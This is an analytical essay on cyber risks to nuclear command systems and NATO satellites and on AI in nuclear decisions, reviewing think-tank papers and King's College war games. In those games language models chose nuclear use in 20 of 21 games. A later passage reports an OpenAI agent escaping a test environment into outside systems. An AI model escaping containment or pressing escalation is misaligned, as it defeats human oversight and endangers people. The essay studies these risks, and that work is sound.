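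Suppose country A has secretly disabled most of country B's missiles. A thinks B cannot retaliate, so it stands firm. B thinks its missiles work and expects A to give way, so it stands firm too. Each then increases the pressure on the other until fighting starts. If B had known about the sabotage, it might have backed down. But if A reveals it, B may repair the missiles or dismiss the claim as a bluff. B may also fear losing its remaining missiles, which would give it a reason to fire them early.

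Lindsay (2019) stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly. An attacker can rarely test its software on the real system without risking discovery, so it may also enter a crisis overconfident that the software will work. Lewis and Unal warn about this too.

### Could doubt make leaders more careful?

A leader who thinks his missiles may fail has less reason to start a war with them. Sabotage may also save lives, since software can disable a missile without killing anyone, while bombing its launcher would probably kill people. In June 2019, the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran but called off a missile attack.

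The little evidence available fits restraint better than panic. Fox News' *US waging secret effort against North Korea missile program* reports that the American effort may have rattled North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. He kept testing and turned to other designs, but he did not fire missiles at anyone. Iran did not rush to use its missiles in 2019 either. In January 2020, after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, so whatever the United States did in June 2019 had not permanently disabled Iran's missile force.

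Neither case is a good test of the theory. North Korea's failures occurred in peacetime tests, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither government seems to have thought it was about to lose its whole force. More broadly, scholars disagree about whether cyber operations provoke retaliation. Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states suffer little blowback from them. Buchanan (2017) rejected that conclusion in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Even if Rovner is right about cyber operations in general, a country that fears for its nuclear deterrent may behave differently.

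Whether sabotaging a missile is worth the risk probably depends most on timing. Disabling one that is about to hit a city has an obvious benefit, but sabotaging a deterrent in peacetime creates the dangers that Lewis and Unal describe, even though the sabotage may never be needed.

### What NATO needs from satellites

NATO's own forces would be exposed to similar attacks, partly because they rely heavily on satellites. The alliance has some ground stations and terminals but owns no satellites, and it gets data from its members and from companies. Unal (2019), in *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets*, identifies six services the alliance needs.

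| Service | What it is for | What losing it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Position, navigation and timing | Guiding weapons, locating forces, synchronising networks | Missiles miss and commanders lose contact with units |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Finding and watching targets | Commanders act on missing or false information |
| Missile defence | Detecting launches | Less warning, and possible unintended escalation |
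| Communications | Carrying orders | Orders do not reach the forces |
| Tracking objects in space | Avoiding collisions and spotting threats | Damage to other satellites |
| Environmental monitoring | Forecasting weather for flights and targeting | Poor planning and less accurate strikes |

Losing one service can disable others. For example, most communications equipment that supports command takes its timing from GPS, the American navigation system. Unal considers navigation and timing the highest priority. She also regards ground terminals as a critical weakness, because they give access to a satellite and usually require no authentication, since authentication would slow operations.

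Some of Unal's evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials blamed Russia when GPS failed in parts of Norway and Finland during a 2018 NATO exercise, but she acknowledges that this was electronic interference, not a cyberattack. She writes that 68% of American munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq used space-based guidance. That figure includes laser-guided and infrared-guided weapons, which do not need satellites to find their targets. She describes an Israeli missile defence system's response to machine-gun fire in 2018 as faulty, yet according to the headline of the newspaper article she cites, the army denied a malfunction.

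### How nuclear forces connect to the alliance

*Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020) describes two main connections between nuclear forces and NATO. The first is the estimated 150 American B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Only the US president can authorise their use, and American personnel would have to release electronic locks before allied pilots could carry the bombs. The host countries control access to the bases, so in practice they could refuse to take part. Their formal right to be consulted applies only "time and circumstances permitting".

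The second is Britain's submarine force, which the government committed to NATO in 1962. Only the prime minister can order a launch, and can do so without consulting allies if supreme national interests are at stake. Orders reportedly go out from a very low frequency radio station at Skelton in northern England, and a NATO broadcast system provides another route. The submarines' Trident missiles are thought to navigate by the stars and by sensing their own motion, so they do not need GPS. The submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire, which leaves time to check a doubtful warning. France keeps its nuclear forces outside NATO's planning.

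Afina and colleagues find weaknesses in the systems around these weapons. In 2018, Pentagon auditors found weak passwords, unencrypted storage devices and a flaw unrepaired since 1990 at companies and bases holding missile defence data. That year, testers also failed to follow the approved plan for examining the software that turns American policy decisions into military operations, so they never tried an advanced attack on it.

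Sharing adds other problems. Several members still use Soviet-era equipment. Turkey's purchase of a Russian air-defence system raised fears that Moscow would learn the secrets of the F-35 aircraft. After the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut power to Incirlik air base, which holds about 50 of the B61s, and the base ran on backup power for five days.

Most of these examples concern missile defence, conventional forces or physical security, and none shows an intruder reaching NC3. Afina and colleagues acknowledge that some known incidents may pose no meaningful threat to it. They warn against "false stress" as well as false confidence, because exaggerated fear can distort decisions and waste money. They consider a host country using the bombs without American consent the most worrying scenario, but this seems doubtful because the electronic locks are there to prevent it.

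### When a conventional attack looks like a nuclear one

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for both nuclear and conventional forces. Afina and colleagues take their account of its dangers from the American scholar James Acton.

In a conventional war, Russia might launch a cyberattack on the American satellites that detect missile launches, to stop NATO from intercepting its non-nuclear missiles. Those satellites would also warn of a nuclear strike, so Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing one. It could not quickly establish who was responsible, what they intended or when the satellites would recover. It might then put its nuclear forces on alert, which Moscow could misread in turn, leading to inadvertent escalation.

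In Acton's other route, a state plans to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons if necessary. An attack on that state's command systems threatens its ability to do this, so it may strike the weapons before it loses that ability.

Afina and colleagues are sceptical because they think Acton's scenarios force states into an aggressive posture and leave out human judgment. "Escalation is a choice," they write. The false alarms of the Cold War partly support them, but leaders can also choose to escalate because they have misread an attack. Declared US policy adds to the danger, because the 2018 nuclear policy review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead Washington to consider using nuclear weapons.

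The law of armed conflict may also limit such attacks. Attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets, take precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Navigation satellites serve airlines and banks as well as armies, and Afina and colleagues think it almost impossible to guarantee that a cyberattack on a shared system would comply with these rules. They accept that some civilian damage may be lawful. They also note that lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict, and therefore about whether these rules would apply.

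In this discussion, "dual-use" can mean shared by nuclear and conventional forces or shared by soldiers and civilians. Only civilian use creates the problem of distinguishing military from civilian targets. A purely military warning satellite could be a lawful target even if attacking it risked nuclear war.

### A Russian critique

Pavel Karasev, a researcher at Moscow State University, reviewed the 2020 paper for the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank the Russian government helped found. He praises its research but says its failure to propose any joint measures with Russia or other rivals "essentially nullifies" its recommendations.

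The omission matters because preventing a misunderstanding over a disabled satellite requires both governments to cooperate, and the 2013 hotline agreement was a step towards that. But stronger passwords and repaired software would protect NATO whatever Moscow did. GPS jamming, which Karasev does not mention, makes cooperation harder.

He also argues, less convincingly, that a side may be tempted to strike first if it alone secures its command systems. Secure networks help a government's orders get through, but they do not protect its cities from retaliation. They also make the government less afraid of losing control of its weapons, so it feels less pressure to fire early.

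Karasev would give the nuclear powers the main responsibility for securing NC3, while Afina and colleagues want all allies to share it. He is right about submarines and launch networks, which other allies do not run, but host countries provide much of the security around the American bombs. He also disputes Afina and colleagues' claim that only a few actors have highly sophisticated cyber capabilities, citing estimates that more than 60 countries have cyber weapons. Both claims can be true, because most cyber weapons could not get into a nuclear network. His point about blame is stronger, because no international body establishes who carried out a cyberattack. Governments therefore name culprits on their own authority, and the paper offers no remedy.

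### Satellites since 2019

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers attacked the KA-SAT satellite network of the American company Viasat. They disabled customers' modems, not the satellite itself, and cut off tens of thousands of people across Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attack supported Unal's concern about ground equipment.

*Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks* (Cournoyer, 2025) updates Unal's study. Starlink, a network of small satellites owned by the American company SpaceX, helped Ukrainian forces keep communicating. Companies now provide more than 70% of the satellite communications used for defence. Commercial systems give commanders more ways to send messages, but they may not meet military security standards, and their private owners can influence how a war goes. Military use of these systems also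 means that more civilians depend on networks an enemy has reason to attack.

NATO declared space a domain of military operations in 2019 and said in 2021 that an attack there could trigger its mutual defence clause. It still relies on its members' satellites. In 2023 it began a programme to combine their surveillance data, and 18 countries had joined by the time Cournoyer wrote.

Cournoyer recommends mitigation, adaptation and resilience measures. Mitigation includes encryption, intrusion detection and stricter rules for buying equipment. Adaptation means training forces to switch to simpler technology when satellites fail. Resilience means having backups, including ways to navigate without GPS. These navigation methods have limits, since motion sensors drift over time and a missile that steers by matching the terrain needs its whole route planned in advance.

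The plan assumes that NATO will stay intact. Only a few members can provide space support, and Cournoyer warns that an American withdrawal would severely damage intelligence sharing and joint space operations. Trump had already questioned whether he would defend allies that spent too little on their armed forces.

A network of many small satellites, like Starlink, can survive the loss of any one of them. Cournoyer cautions that it may still be as vulnerable to cyberattack as a few large satellites. Thousands of satellites that run the same software can share the same flaw, and so can the terminals on the ground.

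## Whether AI makes nuclear decisions safer or more dangerous

Chatham House researchers have written about AI in nuclear command, control and communications since 2018, at first briefly, in work on other subjects. Unal and Lewis worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. They also feared that governments would hand decisions to systems that learn from experience instead of following fixed rules. They thought close monitoring could reduce the bias, but only if the people involved were sceptical and the algorithms could examine incoming information critically.

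Afina and colleagues took a more mixed view two years later, in the 2020 Chatham House paper on NATO's networks. They wrote that machine learning "may challenge NC3", without explaining how, but also that modelling, simulation and the analysis of large data sets might help leaders who had very little time.

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Marion Messmer (2025) sees promise in AI for early warning if it gives leaders more time, but wants to keep it out of launch decisions. She worries about false alarms, outputs that nobody can explain and the shortage of data from past nuclear crises. A Chatham House article of March 2026, which ThinkTankWeekly's *AI and National Security* (2026) summarises, is instead about whether governments or AI companies have control when national security is at stake.

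AI could read sensor data, advise leaders or have the power to launch nuclear weapons. Messmer's hopes for AI are mostly about reading sensor data, and her worry about scarce data matters most when AI advises leaders.

### AI that reads sensor data

If analysts needed four minutes to assess a warning and a model needed one, the leader would gain three minutes out of an intercontinental missile's flight time of about half an hour. This would help only if the government used the time to check the warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". AI would give a president longer to think by delivering information faster, but not by speeding up the decision itself.

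A model can also raise false alarms. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that governments fear missing a stealthy attack as well as mistakenly detecting one, and that this fear may push them towards more automation. Such a government would probably set a low threshold for alarms and get more false ones. If one model reads both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in it can produce two matching false alarms, so the two sensors no longer provide independent evidence of an attack.

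Messmer distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow a fixed logic, from neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. It is hard to find out why a neural network reached its answer. This matters to a duty officer, who could discount an alarm if he knew it was based on a bright patch at the edge of a cloud.

### Would simulated data solve the shortage?

Messmer argues that a model trained on other crises is likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because so few nuclear crises have occurred. The argument is weaker for detecting missiles than for judging intentions. Satellites have recorded a great many missile tests, space launches and wartime missile attacks, and a rocket's exhaust is hot whatever the politics. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, known as SIPRI, made a similar distinction in a June 2025 paper. AI may predict very well where a ballistic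 missile will land, since that follows from physical laws, and still fail to infer what a government is thinking. (Patricia Lewis sits on SIPRI's governing board, which is not responsible for its authors' views.)

Engineers can add to the recordings by simulating rocket exhaust, clouds and sunlight, but only in conditions they have thought of. The designers of the Soviet satellites had not allowed for the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm, so a simulation they built might have left it out too.

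Even with simulation, it is also hard to show that a system's false alarm rate is very low. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, and the days are independent, testers can be 95% confident only that its daily false alarm rate is below about 3/n. Ten years without a false alarm would show that the rate is below about 1 in 1,200, but showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 820 years. Engineers can test faster by replaying old recordings, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the recordings.

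The shortage is much harder to overcome for crises. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the whole of NC3 during a real crisis, and he calls war games and exercises crucial but insufficient. A simulated crisis reflects its designer's beliefs about how leaders behave, so a model trained on it will learn those beliefs, and generating more crises from the same beliefs would not correct them.

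### When human approval adds little

Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a person will approve any decision. To show why this may fail, Messmer cites the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising it. She writes of several aircraft, but the confirmed losses were two, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, with three airmen killed. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no link to the wider picture of air traffic, so they had little information besides the output they were supposed to check.

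The Patriot system in 2003 ran on programmed rules, not a neural network, so the case supports Messmer's point about time but not her suggestion that rules-based systems are safer. SIPRI similarly observes that people who fully understand a system's logic may still be unable to check its output if they have to act quickly or the data are too complex.

Messmer also cites Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, whose operators reportedly had too little time to verify its recommendations. They were rushed largely because there were so many names, and commanders could have ordered them to work more slowly, which is not an option when a missile is incoming. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that a Pakistani adviser said his country had 30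 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. AI could have identified the type of missile sooner, but radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) gives a more useful test than whether a human is present. Decision-makers should know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The Patriot crew had that authority but not enough time to use it.

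### AI that advises leaders

Some advisory systems organise information, some predict what will happen and some recommend what to do. SIPRI warns that even a system that only organises information can steer a leader through what it displays and the wording it uses. Automation bias is most dangerous with this kind of system, because the leader may never notice anything to question.

Shanahan is more concerned about AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's conventional forces. The summary goes into a broader assessment, which a president planning a nuclear response reads without knowing that AI was involved. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them, so an error could spread widely. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments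 that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would not show readers where the text is wrong. He also considered the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for this work. Models have since become much more capable, which addresses his concern about brittleness more than his concern about opacity.

Experts disagree about how far this has gone. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A year later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces were racing to do so. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, and he gives no example of a system in use. But Shanahan's claim does not fit easily with the Strategic Command statement he quotes. SIPRI (2026) found official positions in China, India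 and the United States unclear, so it had to rely heavily on technical journals, media reports and industry sources.

### The King's College London war games

The best-known evidence about how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis comes from war games at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

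On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, described without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made the action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

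At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. Most nuclear use was tactical, and all-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less severe choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

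The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for threats, then quotes Payne using it for tactical strikes. Both uses are correct, since both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of games and at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95%. These are shares of games, not of the models' decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, and a single strike was enough for it to count as a game with nuclear use.

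The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. No people played under the same rules, so the games cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

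The games also tested language models as leaders, a role that Payne says nobody proposes to give them. The models read descriptions of a crisis, not sensor data, so the results do not show whether AI can tell a missile from sunlight. The results are more relevant to AI advice, because a model that chooses escalation as a leader might also recommend it. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

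GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline, which is the finding most relevant to testing advisers. Without a deadline, it used them 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the two varied together. Even so, real nuclear decisions have deadlines, and an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaves under one.

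### AI that can launch

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such experiments distract from the real dangers. Leaders will not hand AI the most important decision of their lives, and would face a public outcry if they proposed it. Armed forces want AI to find moving targets in conventional war, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

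This argument is convincing about launch authority. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for ordering a strike if an attack had killed the leadership, but it kept a human crew in the process. The article is less convincing about advice. It says that leaders would not blindly follow AI against their own judgment, but automation bias shapes that judgment. The article itself reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images.

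An AI system might also reach functions nobody meant to give it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside systems. The European Leadership Network sees this as a reason to put several layers of barriers around AI tools, though it notes that the incident does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command. Kimball wants governments to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation.

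The AI Frontiers article predicts that the danger will come from arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. For example, it says that hypersonic gliders, which are manoeuvring weapons launched by rocket, cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to under ten. That probably overstates the change for a country with warning satellites, which can detect the rocket at launch. The glider's low path mainly delays detection by ground radar, which leaves leaders less time to get a second, independent confirmation.

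AI could also make war more likely without being part of NC3. Shanahan and SIPRI both worry about systems that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons a country counts on to survive a first strike. SIPRI thinks large and varied arsenals will remain fairly secure in the near term, but smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may not. Keeping a human in charge of launches would not remove the pressure to fire before these weapons are lost. Fear of sabotage also creates pressure to fire early.

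### What governments have promised

Messmer proposes that all nuclear-armed states join the commitment to human control that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, or at least make their own statements. She also wants them to resume strategic stability talks and include AI in them. Governments have made several promises about human control, and their wording differs in important ways.

| Date | Who | What the promise covers |
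|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | Britain, France, Pakistan, United States and other states | Human control and involvement in nuclear decision-making |
| November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | China, United States | Human involvement in military decisions by AI |

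The Biden–Xi statement affirms the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than Messmer's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, because a president who followed an AI system's advice to launch would still be honouring it. The 2022 text is stronger because it includes the word "informing", which covers warning and advice, though Shanahan notes that the text does not mention AI. He adds that the US State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI and then dropped it.

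These statements cover five of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving out Russia, India, Israel and North Korea. SIPRI likewise counted just over half as having made an explicit commitment in 2025. Su and colleagues find broad support for human control among Russian experts and some retired Indian officers, but those experts' and officers' views do not bind either government.

The newest promise followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who announced it on 20 November, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would presumably include a nuclear launch (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

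Wider diplomacy has achieved less. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in NC3 in late 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, nevertheless thinks countries may find it easier to agree on AI than on other nuclear subjects. The two American–Chinese promises, made under different US presidents, support this view, but the AI Frontiers article argues that the first was easy to make because neither leader would have considered letting AI decide.

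In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for longer decision times, reviews of whether AI could manipulate or take control of nuclear forces, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The signatories did not represent governments, so the declaration binds no state. The European Leadership Network suggests starting with measures that need no treaty, such as hotlines for AI incidents and notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.

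A treaty would be hard to verify. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains why inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not suit AI. Bombs need rare materials that leave measurable traces, while software is easy to copy and has many uses. Training the largest models takes supercomputers, which are hard to hide, but a finished model can run on far less equipment inside a closed warning centre. Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. That claim matters less for NC3, where the weapons that could cause a catastrophe already exist.

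They prefer to borrow staged release, audits and risk assessments from drug regulation, and to follow the example of the UN's climate panel, which collects evidence for governments. Military secrecy would limit both approaches. The independent audits of AI in nuclear operations that Kimball proposes would need access that armed forces rarely grant to outsiders, and the scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 covers only non-military uses. Lowering the readiness of nuclear forces, which the European Leadership Network also recommends, would sometimes be easier to check, for instance where a state stores warheads away from its land-based missiles. It would also give leaders more time, whether or not the warning centre's software was reliable.
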